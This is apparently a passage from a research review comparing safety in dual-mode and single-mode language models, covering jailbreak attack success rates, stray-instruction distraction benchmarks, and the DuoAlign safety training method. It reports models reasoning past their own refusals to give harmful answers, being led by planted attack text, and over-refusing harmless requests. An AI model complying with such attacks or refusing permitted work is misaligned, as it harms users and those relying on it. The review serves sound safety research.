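| *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* | SorryBench, trace or answer | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* | SorryBench, answer only | 11.5% | 8.8% |
| Yang | AdvBench, one automated attack | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| Yang | HarmBench, the same attack | 26.0% | 13.0% |
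| Wang and colleagues | AdvBench, plain requests | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | AdvBench, six attacks | 48.0% | 24.4% |

Qwen3-8B is less safe in thinking mode in every row, but the gap ranges from under 2 points to almost 24. No single figure describes the gap because it depends on the prompts, attacks and counting rules.

A short system prompt can also change the gap between the two modes. When the Peking University group told Qwen3-8B that it was a safe assistant that should refuse harmful requests, the attack success rate on the attacked AdvBench prompts fell to 9.2% with thinking and 1.2% without, shrinking the gap from 23.6 points to 8.0. On HarmBench, the same prompt shrank the gap from 22.4 points to 7.2.

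Adding three example refusals to this system prompt then made both modes worse. The rate rose from 9.2% to 22.4% in thinking mode, but only from 1.2% to 3.1% in non-thinking mode. A developer who tests a safety prompt with thinking turned off could therefore misjudge how well it works with thinking turned on.

### A different pattern in SafeRBench

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *SafeRBench* that the effect of thinking reverses twice as Qwen3 models get larger. They assembled 1,128 harmful requests, balanced across six subjects and three levels of severity, but wrote no attacks. They scored the answers on whether the model refused, how risky the answer was, and how practical its content would be to carry out.

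Thinking made Qwen3-0.6B riskier. Mid-sized models refused more often with thinking on, and their answers were less risky and less practical to act on. The largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, again gave riskier answers with thinking on. This last result comes from one model, so it is weak evidence for a general rule about size.

The improvement at middle sizes seems to contradict the results above, where Qwen3-4B, 8B and 32B were all less safe when thinking. Part of the disagreement may come from scoring, since Gao and colleagues scored only answers for this comparison, while the Huawei study's results on plain requests also count harmful traces. A middle-sized model could write traces that a classifier flags and still refuse plain requests more reliably than it would without thinking.

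The prompts probably matter as well. Rewordings and attacks may exploit reasoning in a way that plain requests do not, and the Peking University group found a much larger gap for Qwen3-8B under attack. But the group's small gap on plain requests was still in the opposite direction from SafeRBench's, so the prompts can't be the whole explanation unless the group's judge was also counting traces.

The scoring also differs. SafeRBench grades risk from 0 to 3, so a few severe answers can outweigh several mild ones, while attack success rate counts every unsafe response equally. A mode could therefore give more unsafe answers and still have a lower average risk. Scoring responses to the same prompts with both methods would show how much of the disagreement comes from the scoring.

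### Stray instructions in a document

The mode gap can also be measured for the second kind of robustness, ignoring instructions that the user didn't give. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this called DistractionIF. Each test pairs a task, such as translating a document, with a document that contains three stray instructions. These look like benign leftovers from ordinary work, such as an editor's note to shorten a paragraph or a label asking for a particular file format.

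To pass a test, a model has to do the task, ignore all three distractions and keep the right format. A model that made independent errors, ignored each distraction 72% of the time and made no other mistakes would pass only about 37% of the tests.

With thinking off, larger Qwen3 models did worse. The pass rate fell from 66.0% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 37.6% for the 235-billion-parameter one. To find out why, Su and colleagues used the probabilities each model gave to correct responses and to a fixed set of distracted ones to measure how surprising each kind was to the model. For the smallest model, the distracted responses were 2.24 times as surprising as the correct ones. For Qwen3-32B, they were only 1.30 times as surprising, so the wrong behaviour was almost as natural for the larger model as the right one.

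Turning thinking on lowered the scores of the dense Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters and use all their weights for every token. It raised the scores of three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Two of these, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, are single models with a thinking switch. The third, with 80 billion parameters, is a pair of separate models.

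Thinking had opposite effects on Qwen3-30B-A3B and the dense Qwen3-32B, which have about the same total number of parameters, so total size alone can't explain the pattern. Su and colleagues caution that they can't separate architecture from scale, because the largest mixture-of-experts models have no dense equivalents.

Thinking can also affect the two kinds of robustness in opposite ways within one model. In the Huawei study, thinking made Qwen3-30B-A3B less safe on harmful requests, even when the study counted only its answers. In DistractionIF, thinking made the same model better at ignoring stray instructions. A developer who turned thinking off to get safer refusals from this model might make it easier to distract.

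Further training can reduce this weakness in a model that already has both modes. Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on 2,000 examples, rewarding it for doing the task and ignoring the distractions. Its pass rate rose from 54.0% to 66.0% when the task and document came in one message, and from 60.0% to 75.5% when the task was in the system prompt. Scores on two general tests of instruction following rose slightly. Deliberately planted instructions may be harder to resist than the harmless leftover instructions in this benchmark, so these results are only a rough guide to how the model would handle attacks.

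### Does the model talk itself past a refusal?

One explanation for the gap on harmful requests is that a model can use its reasoning to justify answering. Yang found that in successful attacks, the models often wrote in their traces that a request was illegal or unethical but continued anyway, commonly on the grounds that the information was for educational purposes.

A similar failure occurs on harmless tasks. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number and one supported its claim with impossible statistics. In the customer-retention scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 spotted the flaw every time when it reviewed that claim alone. When it reviewed the full discussion, it questioned the statistics in only 15% of its traces, and in 65% of those it still endorsed the source. The experiment shows that a model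 can notice a problem in its trace without changing its answer, though it doesn't compare thinking with non-thinking.

This evidence does not prove that the reasoning causes the harmful answers. A model that would have complied anyway still has to write a trace, and an educational purpose may be the most natural thing to put in it. In the Huawei figures, about half of the unsafe answers followed traces that the classifier considered safe. This is compatible with the other finding, despite the slight tension, because a trace can argue for answering without containing anything harmful itself.

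A better test is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. Yang added text that made the models begin their reasoning with a concern for safety. Under one attack on AdvBench, this cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 40.2% to zero but had almost no effect on Qwen3-0.6B. The start of a trace can evidently influence what follows, but some of the drop could come with more over-refusal.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) measured compliance on 2,500 harmful prompts, chosen to be difficult, and over-refusal on 2,885 harmless ones. A similar safety-minded opening reduced Qwen3-8B's compliance from 86.9% to 68.2% but raised its over-refusal from 6.0% to 13.5%. For Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, compliance fell from 70.6% to 30.7% and over-refusal rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. At least part of the drop in compliance came from the models refusing more prompts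 in general, including harmless ones.

### Longer output and more usable answers

A thinking response contains more text, so there are more places for something harmful to appear. This clearly matters when the trace is judged along with the answer, but it is a less convincing explanation when only the answer is judged. Yang found that successful attacks tended to have very long traces. However, complying may cause the length, since a refusal is usually short and a detailed answer usually takes longer to plan. Across the 19 reasoning models that Gao and colleagues tested, those with longer and more complex responses tended to give slightly less risky answers.

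Thinking might also make harmful answers more useful, so a judge that looks for workable instructions would find more of them even if the model refused just as often. Gao and colleagues give a similar explanation for Qwen3-235B-A22B, which they describe as having an "always-help" tendency. With thinking on, it recognised harmful intent less often than Qwen3-14B did, and its answers were much more practical than those of Qwen3-32B. But thinking made answers less practical at middle sizes, so the explanation does not apply to the whole Qwen3 family.

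In Ri and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B complied with more harmful prompts when thinking, and neither explanation fully accounts for the difference. They ran their classifiers only on the final answer, so harmful text in the trace could not affect the result. They also recorded only whether the model refused or complied, not how useful its answer was.

### What the model has settled before it thinks

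For each prompt, Ri and colleagues generated 32 answers with thinking and 32 without, and recorded whether most answers in each mode were refusals. Across four models, 70–97% of prompts had the same outcome in both modes. Where thinking changed the outcome, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning mostly became more willing to answer, on harmful and harmless prompts alike. GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse both, and no model improved on both sets of prompts.

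Only Qwen3-8B is strictly a dual-mode model. Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning are reasoning models, so their results without thinking are less informative, because their developers never trained them to skip the trace. The same problem affects *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which found that several reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were much safer with their reasoning disabled.

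Ri and colleagues then tested how early the outcome becomes predictable. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of the trace, before the model had written any reasoning, to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Given one prompt that the model went on to refuse and one that it answered, the classifier ranked the pair correctly 84–95% of the time. A classifier that saw only the text of the first token did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

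They also cut traces short and generated eight answers from each unfinished trace. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals among the eight answers. This is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. With only the first 20% of the trace, the average disagreement was already below 0.2, which would correspond to about one dissenting answer in twenty if every trace had the same mixture. Later reasoning rarely changed the outcome. Although 15–34% of traces contained a sentence-level shift between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance, 71–92% of these shifts had no significant effect on the answer.

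This is strong evidence against the idea that models carefully weigh most requests before deciding, but weaker evidence against reasoning as a cause of the safety gap between modes. When converted to yes-or-no answers, the predictions were 76–88% accurate, with refusals and compliance weighted equally. The remaining errors are more than large enough to include a gap of a few percentage points, and the prompts where thinking changes the outcome may be the borderline ones that the classifier gets wrong. Reasoning can also lead a model to decide to answer within the first fifth of its trace.

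The result also suggests that thinking mode might start out more willing to answer. The mode switch comes before the first token of the trace, so it can affect the model's internal state before any reasoning begins. This would fit Qwen3-8B's increase in compliance on harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, and the large effect of a single system prompt, which also acts before the trace.

Training could produce such a difference. If a developer's safety examples mostly show direct refusals, while its thinking examples mostly show problems being solved, the model may learn to associate an open thinking block with finding an answer. A.X K2 had proportionally fewer safety examples in its thinking data and was easier to attack in that mode. Thinking makes GPT-OSS-20B more cautious, and traces printed in the Huawei study show it checking requests against OpenAI's policy. The drawback is that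 it refuses 44.9% of Ri and colleagues' harmless prompts. Differences in training would better explain why the gap varies by developer than any general property of reasoning would.

A tester could distinguish the two accounts by predicting refusals from the model's internal state at the start of its response in both modes. If the gap is already present at that point, the reasoning didn't create it. Ri and colleagues made this prediction only for thinking traces in their main experiments.

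## Training both modes to be safe together

A developer who finds that one mode is easier to attack can turn that mode off, add a safety prompt, or train the model further. In *One Model, Two Modes* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues try further training on vision-language models, which take images and text together. Their method, DuoAlign, trains both modes at once, and they describe it as the first joint safety training designed for dual-mode vision-language models.

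### Where the two modes disagree

The researchers first measured the problem in Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B. They took their harmful requests from *USB* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covers 61 kinds of risk and four combinations of risky or safe images and text. In one combination, the image and the text each look harmless but are dangerous together. The hard version, USB-Hard, contains the requests that 12 open models handled worst, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge makes it "harder but potentially biased". Claude Sonnet 4 responded safely to 91% of the ordinary version and 78% of the hard one.

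The DuoAlign team used 384 requests from USB-Hard and collected one answer to each request in each mode. The table shows the results before any new training. The rows for failures in non-thinking mode only and in both modes were calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

| Outcome on USB-Hard | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in both modes | 40.5% | 41.3% | 44.5% |
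| Unsafe in thinking mode only | 24.5% | 26.4% | 19.5% |
| Unsafe in non-thinking mode only | 4.7% | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| Unsafe in both modes | 30.3% | 27.9% | 30.8% |
| Mode gap (points) | 19.7 | 21.8 | 14.3 |

The attack success rate was 14.3 to 21.8 points higher in thinking mode across the three models. These figures count only final answers, so harmful traces don't explain the gap, although they explained much of the gap in the text models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*. Judging the trace as well raised the thinking-mode rate by less than two points in every model.

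The top row is the dual-mode safe rate. If J(a) is 1 when the judge finds an answer unsafe and 0 otherwise, it is the probability over harmful requests that

J(a_thinking) = J(a_non-thinking) = 0

Qwen3.5-4B handles 40.5% of requests safely in both modes (its dual-mode rate), another 4.7% only in thinking mode, and another 24.5% only in non-thinking mode. Thinking mode is therefore safe on 45.2% of requests and non-thinking mode on 65.0%. An attacker who tries each mode once succeeds on the 59.5% of requests that fail in at least one mode, compared with about 55% in thinking mode alone.

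The two modes tend to fail on the same requests. If their failures were independent, only 29% of requests (0.452 × 0.650) would get safe responses in both modes.

The mode gap is the difference between two shares of requests, those on which only the thinking mode fails and those on which only the non-thinking mode fails. The total disagreement is their sum. For Qwen3.5-4B, the gap is 24.5 − 4.7, or about 20 points, but the modes disagree on 24.5 + 4.7 = 29.2% of requests. A model that failed on 15% of requests only when thinking and on a different 15% only when not thinking would have no mode gap, but its dual-mode safe rate would be 15 points below the safe rate of either mode.

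Some of the disagreement is probably chance. The models' outputs are partly random, so two runs of the same mode would also disagree on some requests. But if the modes were equally safe, failures only in thinking mode would be about as common as failures only in non-thinking mode. In these models, they are 3.8 to 5.9 times as common.

### The safer mode also refuses more

A model could get a perfect dual-mode safe rate by refusing everything, so the researchers also measure a dual-mode answer rate, the share of harmless requests that neither mode refuses. They use 300 harmless requests from *MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which were collected because they look risky. In one, a girl is holding a parrot and the user asks whether it is safe to "put it in a cage". Models often take "it" to mean the girl.

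Before training, Qwen3.5-4B answered 86.5% of the harmless requests in both modes, Qwen3.5-9B answered 83.9% and Gemma-4-E4B answered 83.0%. The published scores imply that non-thinking mode refused roughly 13–16% of these requests and thinking mode only about 2–6%. Non-thinking mode therefore limits how many harmless requests get an answer in both modes, while thinking mode limits how many harmful ones get a safe response in both.

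This resembles the trade-off that Ri and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B, where thinking made the model more likely to answer both harmful and harmless prompts. Making thinking mode copy non-thinking mode would prevent some unsafe answers but would also make it refuse more harmless prompts.

### Separate rewards for the trace and the answer

DuoAlign extends GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same prompt. For each request, the model writes four responses in thinking mode and four in non-thinking mode. The method ignores any response that reaches the length limit before finishing.

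For a harmful request, a judge model gives each unsafe answer a reward of −1 and each safe answer a reward of 0.6, whether it is a refusal or a helpful safety warning. The researchers chose not to grade safe answers by quality because the model might learn to please the judge instead.

The trace gets its own reward:

r_trace = max(r_answer − λ · J(trace and answer together), −1), with λ = 1

If the model writes a harmful trace and then refuses, the answer gets a reward of 0.6 and the trace gets 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. Training applies each reward only to the trace or answer tokens it was computed for, so it can discourage the trace without discouraging the refusal.

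This separation works in one direction only. When the answer is unsafe, the trace also gets −1, even if nothing in the trace was harmful. That case may be common. In *Think in Safety*, Lou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested five vision-language reasoning models on one set of harmful requests and found that 29–47% of responses had a safe trace followed by an unsafe answer, while only 4–14% had the reverse. Penalising a safe trace makes sense if it led to the unsafe answer, but less sense if the answer didn't depend on it.

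For harmless requests, the judge considers whether the response is harmless, how helpful it is, and whether it answers, warns or refuses. Refusing lowers the reward. The training set has 1,500 harmful requests, 1,500 harmless ones, 700 visual mathematics problems and 300 general instructions. The mathematics problems have checkable answers and help preserve the model's reasoning. Responses to the general instructions earn no reward, but a penalty keeps them close to the original model's.

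Training has two stages. For the first, the researchers keep a harmful request only if at least one of the original model's eight responses to it is unsafe. Before the second, they select new harmful requests in the same way, but with responses from the partly trained model. Without this selection, the model would give eight safe responses to more and more requests and learn nothing from them.

### When every thinking answer is unsafe

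A harder problem arises when all the responses in one mode fail, because GRPO gives no training signal when every reward in a group is equal.

Suppose a model gives four unsafe answers to a harmful request in thinking mode, each with a reward of −1, and four safe answers in non-thinking mode, each with a reward of 0.6. If the two modes are treated as separate groups, neither gives a training signal, although the model clearly needs to learn to answer safely in thinking mode.

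DuoAlign keeps a separate average for each mode but divides by the standard deviation of all eight rewards. Here the overall average is −0.2 and every reward is 0.8 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.8. The signal within thinking mode is still (−1 − (−1)) / 0.8 = 0. When non-thinking mode has the higher average, however, the method adds a cross-mode term to each thinking response:

γ · (r − μ_non-thinking) / σ, with γ = 0.5

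This gives 0.5 × (−1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = −1.0 for each of the four unsafe answers. DuoAlign then multiplies this value by a weight that is larger for the mode with the lower average. The weight is 0.7 for each mode when they do equally well. Here it is about 0.9 for thinking mode, so the signal becomes roughly −0.9 before a small correction across the batch.

The non-thinking mode contributes only its average reward, and the model is not trained to copy that mode's safe answers. In this case, training makes four unsafe answers less likely without providing a safe example in thinking mode.

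If one of the four thinking answers is safe, the model has something to reinforce, and the standard deviation is about 0.77. The cross-mode term leaves the safe answer's signal at about +1.5 but, because the other mode is safer, triples the penalty for each unsafe answer from −0.5 to −1.5.

The cross-mode term never uses thinking mode as the reference for non-thinking mode. If non-thinking mode is weaker, it only gets a larger weight. This suits the three models' safety gap, but thinking mode can be the better reference for other faults. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models for leaked reasoning, repetition, contradictions and unsupported justifications in their visible answers. Non-thinking mode had more of these faults, by up to 48.6 points, though the test was built partly from difficult non-thinking responses, which probably widened the gap.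 Compared with rewarding correctness alone, adding penalties for the four faults to reinforcement learning cut the share of faulty non-thinking answers by 13 to 14 points in two Qwen3-VL models and changed accuracy by less than a point.

### Results against seven other methods

The researchers compared DuoAlign with seven existing methods, none of them designed for two modes. Three need no training: AdaShield adds a protective prompt, ECSO converts the image to text, and ETA checks and corrects responses as the model writes them. Three others fine-tune the model on safety examples. VLGuard, from *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), uses 2,000 images. *Think in Safety* adds safety reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. MIRage, from *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025), uses requests with several images and explanations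 of why they are unsafe. The seventh, *SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025), uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for correctly labelling the image, the text and the combination as safe or unsafe before it responds.

The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-4B, with the safe rate and mode gap measured on USB-Hard.

| Method | Safe in both modes | Harmless requests answered in both | Harmonic mean | Mode gap (points) |
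|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 40.5% | 86.5% | 55.1% | 19.7 |
| AdaShield | 61.1% | 20.8% | 31.0% | 32.2 |
| ECSO | 43.9% | 86.2% | 58.1% | 16.3 |
| ETA | 43.6% | 84.8% | 57.6% | 19.9 |
| VLGuard | 91.7% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 6.8 |
| Think in Safety | 95.3% | 24.5% | 39.0% | 1.3 |
| MIRage | 79.6% | 59.5% | 68.1% | 10.1 |
| SafeGRPO | 46.9% | 81.9% | 59.6% | 16.7 |
| DuoAlign | 67.6% | 81.6% | 74.0% | 2.8 |

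DuoAlign ranks fourth on safety alone. VLGuard reaches a much higher 91.7% by refusing almost everything. It answers only 3.7% of the harmless requests in both modes, about 11 out of 300. The harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b), is low whenever either rate is low, so VLGuard scores 7.1%, compared with 47.7% under an ordinary average. Frequent refusals can also make the mode gap misleading. *Think in Safety* has the smallest gap, partly because it makes the model refuse so often in both modes.

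Other tests point to the same weakness in VLGuard. Rong and colleagues found that training on VLGuard raised refusals of the MOSSBench requests from 27% to 98% in Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model. Ding and colleagues trace the problem to VLGuard's examples, in which most responses to unsafe requests are short refusals beginning "I'm sorry". Two models trained on these examples apparently learned to associate images with refusing, since they refused 42% and 49% of a set of harmless instructions when the accompanying image was completely white.

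DuoAlign causes a smaller drop in answers to harmless requests. It raised the share of harmful requests handled safely in both modes by 27.1 percentage points and lowered the share of harmless requests answered in both by 4.9 points. The gain and loss were 31.5 and 7.6 points for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 24.3 and 6.4 points for Gemma.

Whether this is a good trade-off depends on who uses the model. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmless but risky-looking requests for every 10 harmful ones. At Qwen3.5-4B's rates, DuoAlign would make the model respond safely in both modes to about three more of the harmful requests, but refuse about 49 more of the harmless ones in at least one mode. Preventing three harms could still matter more than annoying 49 users. Some of the refusals may also be defensible, since for 9% of the MOSSBench requests, most human reviewers thought an AI could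 not answer without giving harmful content.

Most of the increase in over-refusal occurs in thinking mode. Judging by the published scores, thinking mode's unsafe answers on USB-Hard fell from about 55% to 25% in Qwen3.5-4B, while its refusals of harmless requests rose from about 4% to 11%. Before training, non-thinking mode gave 35% unsafe answers and refused 13% of harmless requests. The trained thinking mode is therefore much safer than the original non-thinking mode, with a similar rate of over-refusal, so DuoAlign did more than make one mode imitate the other.

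The traces became safer too. When an attack counts as successful if either the trace or the answer contains harmful material, the success rate in thinking mode on USB-Hard fell from 54.6% to 26.0%. The model's traces on harmless requests grew to 130% of their original length, so the improvement did not come from thinking less. On five general tests of image understanding, the Qwen models scored about the same as before in both modes, and Gemma lost 1.2 points in non-thinking mode.

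Qwen3.5-4B still gave an unsafe answer in at least one mode to nearly a third of the hard requests. The two modes can also have similar unsafe rates while failing on different requests. The trained Gemma model answered 9.6% of requests unsafely in thinking mode only and 6.5% in non-thinking mode only, so the modes still disagree on 16.1% of requests although their unsafe rates differ by only 3.1 points.

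DuoAlign's lead over the other methods is also less certain on Gemma, where its harmonic mean is 72.5%, against 72.0% for MIRage, a difference of a few requests. The better argument for DuoAlign on that model is that MIRage lowered non-thinking mode's score on the general tests by 3.0 points.

### Which parts of the method matter

The researchers retrained Qwen3.5-4B with parts of DuoAlign removed. These scores are harmonic means from the end of training, so the full method's score differs slightly from the one above.

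| Version | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|
| No added training | 55.1% |
| Training on thinking responses only | 70.2% |
| Both modes, treated separately | 70.6% |
| Both modes in one pooled group | 72.3% |
| DuoAlign without the cross-mode term | 74.7% |
| Full DuoAlign | 75.2% |

Training thinking mode alone produces about three-quarters of the total gain. This is expected, because when only one mode handled a request safely, thinking mode was usually the one that failed. Adding non-thinking responses but treating the modes separately barely helps. The shared standard deviation and the adjustable weights together add another 4.1 points.

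The cross-mode term, the most distinctive part of the method, adds only 0.5 points, which is too small to separate from chance with 384 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones. Requests with four unsafe thinking answers may be too rare for the term to matter much, or the other parts of the method may eventually solve the same cases.

Another way to deal with these cases is to make the model produce some safe responses during training. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) did this with VibeThinker-3B, a text-only reasoning model, in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They gave the model a safety prompt during training, so that even difficult requests would sometimes get a safe response to reinforce, then tested it without the safety prompt. After training on only 30 different prompts, the model gave fewer unsafe responses and largely kept its mathematical ability.

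Their method also scores the trace, but combines the scores into a single reward, with 25% of the weight on the trace and 75% on the answer. A clean refusal after a completely harmful trace therefore still receives 0.75 out of 1, whereas DuoAlign penalises that trace directly. DuoAlign could in principle be combined with the safety prompt, which would supply the safe thinking-mode answers that the cross-mode term cannot.

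### Training compared with steering the trace

The safety-minded opening sentence that Yang adds to the reasoning trace requires no training. With it, 69% of the Qwen3 models' traces contained explicit safety reasoning, up from none.

A company that hosts a model can add a sentence like Yang's to every request, but someone who downloads the weights can leave it out. DuoAlign changes the weights, so its effect stays with the model unless someone trains it away. Yang's sentence also does nothing for non-thinking mode, which has no trace to steer. Yang did not measure over-refusal, so the two methods can't be compared on that. Their benefits are also hard to compare, because the results come from different models, requests and judges, and nobody has tested the two together.

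### How far the results reach

The three models are small, with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters, and every safety test includes an image. Larger models may start with a different gap between modes, and text-only models may respond differently to the training. The tests also used requests fixed in advance, with a single attempt per mode. A determined attacker would try many times and adapt to the trained model, so the dual-mode safe rate could be lower in practice than in these tests.

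All the safety figures depend on judge models. DuoAlign used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to give rewards during training and GPT-6 Luna to measure the results. A second judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, gave consistent overall results. This makes it less likely that the model merely learned the habits of one judge, a risk in Latif and colleagues' experiment, where the same Claude model was used for both training and testing.

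Different judges can still miss the same harmful content. Zheng and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, caught only 7.3% of cases that paired a subtly harmful image with innocent text. Judges can also be too strict. Yang compared three judges with human labels on 1,440 responses from text models, and each judge called some safe responses harmful. Errors like these could change the absolute rates considerably, but they could create a 27-point gain only if they affected trained and untrained models differently.

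The experiment also has no single-mode control, because even the version trained only on thinking responses began as a dual-mode model and kept both modes. The experiment therefore can't show whether merging weakened thinking mode. To test that, the researchers would need matched single-mode models trained on the same safety data.

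## Dual-mode models compared with single-mode models

The obvious models to compare are Alibaba's Qwen3 models, because in July 2025 the company replaced its dual-mode versions with separate thinking and non-thinking models. The newer models are much better at resisting attacks and at routine office tasks, but they differ from the old ones in more than whether the modes are merged. The closest thing to a controlled test of robustness is an experiment on small safety classifiers, which found almost no loss from training both modes together.

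### Qwen3-30B-A3B and its thinking-only successor

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* includes the most direct comparison. The Huawei researchers tested the original Qwen3-30B-A3B in thinking mode and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, a reasoning model of the same size that Alibaba released three months later. Both received the SorryBench requests with attack text added either at the end of the prompt or at the start of the reply. The table gives the share of unsafe responses.

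| Position of the attack text | Part judged | Original, thinking mode | Thinking-only successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | Trace | 11.1% | 0.6% |
| End of the prompt | Answer | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| End of the prompt | Either one | 16.8% | 2.0% |
| Start of the reply | Trace | 27.6% | 10.6% |
| Start of the reply | Answer | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Start of the reply | Either one | 35.0% | 15.2% |

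If either part counts, the successor's rate is about an eighth of the original's in the first attack and less than half in the second.

The first attack contributed little to this difference. The original gave unsafe responses to 15.4% of the SorryBench requests in thinking mode without any added text, and the attack raised that rate by only 1.3 points. Most of the successor's advantage must therefore come from handling the dataset's own requests better, including the ones reworded with known attack techniques.

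In the second attack, much of the improvement is in the traces. The overall rate fell by 19.8 points, but the rate for answers alone fell by only 5.2. The remaining 14.5 points come from fewer responses with a harmful trace followed by a safe answer. A company that hides its model's traces would see only about a quarter of the benefit.

The two models in this comparison have the same size and developer but different post-training. Alibaba made the original by distilling larger dual-mode models, and the successor came from a later round of training that could have used more safety data, better data or different rewards. The Huawei researchers suggest that Qwen's developers may have become more committed to safety; they don't attribute the difference in results to separating the two modes.

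A new generation of models can be much more robust without any change in modes. The same study reports that Mistral's 14-billion-parameter instruct model from December 2025 had a 40.2% lower attack success rate than its 7-billion-parameter instruct model from September 2023, though both only answer directly. Because these models are two years apart and one is twice the size of the other, the figure can't be used to estimate how much Qwen improved in three months. But it shows why a drop in attack success rate alone is poor evidence against merging.

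### The instruct successor, and a gap that survived the split

For direct answers, the matching comparison is between the original's non-thinking mode and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507. The researchers ran this test but published the instruct successor's results only in a bar chart without figures. They report that the July 2025 generation was significantly safer than the original Qwen3 models. They also report that the thinking successor did much better than the instruct one in the overall ranking, which reflects each model's worst results, although both came from the same base model.

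Their other finding about this pair is more useful for judging merging. The thinking successor was less safe than the instruct one when there was no attack text, but safer when the reply began with attack text. The dual-mode Qwen3 models showed the same pattern when the researchers switched thinking on and off.

The gap between Qwen3's modes persisted after Alibaba trained them separately, which suggests that it has more to do with how Alibaba trains models to reason than with merging the modes. The gap shrank in places, since a thinking model that fails on only 2.0% of requests leaves an instruct model little room to be safer, but its direction stayed the same. However, the successors could have inherited the gap from a merged model if Alibaba built them from the dual-mode weights or reused the same training examples.

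### A second single-mode model from the same network

DeepSeek also made a reasoning model by training Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 network on traces from DeepSeek-R1, so in this comparison the later training came from a different company. The rates below are again for SorryBench in thinking mode and count responses with a harmful trace or answer.

| Model | Type | Attack text at end of prompt | Attack text at start of reply |
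|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | dual-mode | 16.1% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | reasoning only | 9.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | dual-mode | 16.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | reasoning only | 2.0% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | reasoning only | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | dual-mode | 22.5% | 39.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | dual-mode | 12.9% | 39.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct | dual-mode | 10.4% | 43.8% |
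| openPangu-Embedded-7B | dual-mode | 10.7% | 36.2% |

DeepSeek's version was safer than Qwen3-8B in the first attack and about the same in the second, although its final answers in the second were unsafe more often (22.5% against 17.8%). Removing the non-thinking mode did not by itself give this network the protection that Alibaba's own successor had.

The six dual-mode models in the table did worse on average than the three reasoning models, at 14.9% compared with 5.6% in the first attack and 38.3% compared with 21.0% in the second. But merging may not explain the gap, because two of the three reasoning models are Alibaba's newer models. The third, DeepSeek's, is at 37.3% in the second attack, close to the dual-mode average.

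The newer release dates of Alibaba's separate models don't fully explain their better safety either. GLM-4.5-Air, Seed-OSS and openPangu came out around the same time, between July and September 2025, and were much less safe. Alibaba may have found better safety training than its competitors that summer, or separating the modes may have helped, and these results fit both explanations.

### Counterexamples at both ends of the ranking

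The study ranked GPT-OSS-20B, which it classes as dual-mode, as the safest of its 32 models. The next two were Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B.

This result is more impressive than it looks, because the ranking rule works against dual-mode models. Each model's score is the average, over five datasets, of its highest attack success rate under any attack setting. Dual-mode models were tested under these settings in both modes, so they had about twice as many chances to produce a bad result. If a dual-mode model's highest rate on every dataset is 20% in thinking mode and 50% in non-thinking mode, its score is 50%. Two separate models with the same behaviour would score 20% and 50%, and the reasoning model would rank far higher than the dual-mode model. The rule is a sensible way to measure the danger when an attacker can choose the mode, but it puts dual-mode models lower in the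 ranking even if merging does no harm.

GPT-OSS-20B is still a weak counterexample, because the researchers largely created its non-thinking mode themselves. GPT-OSS models normally write their reasoning in one channel and their answer in another. The researchers tried to get direct answers by starting the reply in the answer channel, but the model could still write out its reasoning there. These models are therefore closer to reasoning models than to dual-mode ones.

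The forced mode was also clearly more vulnerable to attack. Under the strongest attack at the start of the reply, GPT-OSS-120B had an attack success rate on AdvBench of 0% when it reasoned normally and 35.2% when forced to answer directly. A model that has never learned to answer without reasoning may fail this test for reasons unrelated to merging the two modes.

Three other dual-mode models, GLM-4.5-Air, Seed-OSS and openPangu, ranked below Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small instruct model more than a year older. On one test, an attack at the start of the reply raised Seed-OSS's rate from 0.6% to 96.5%.

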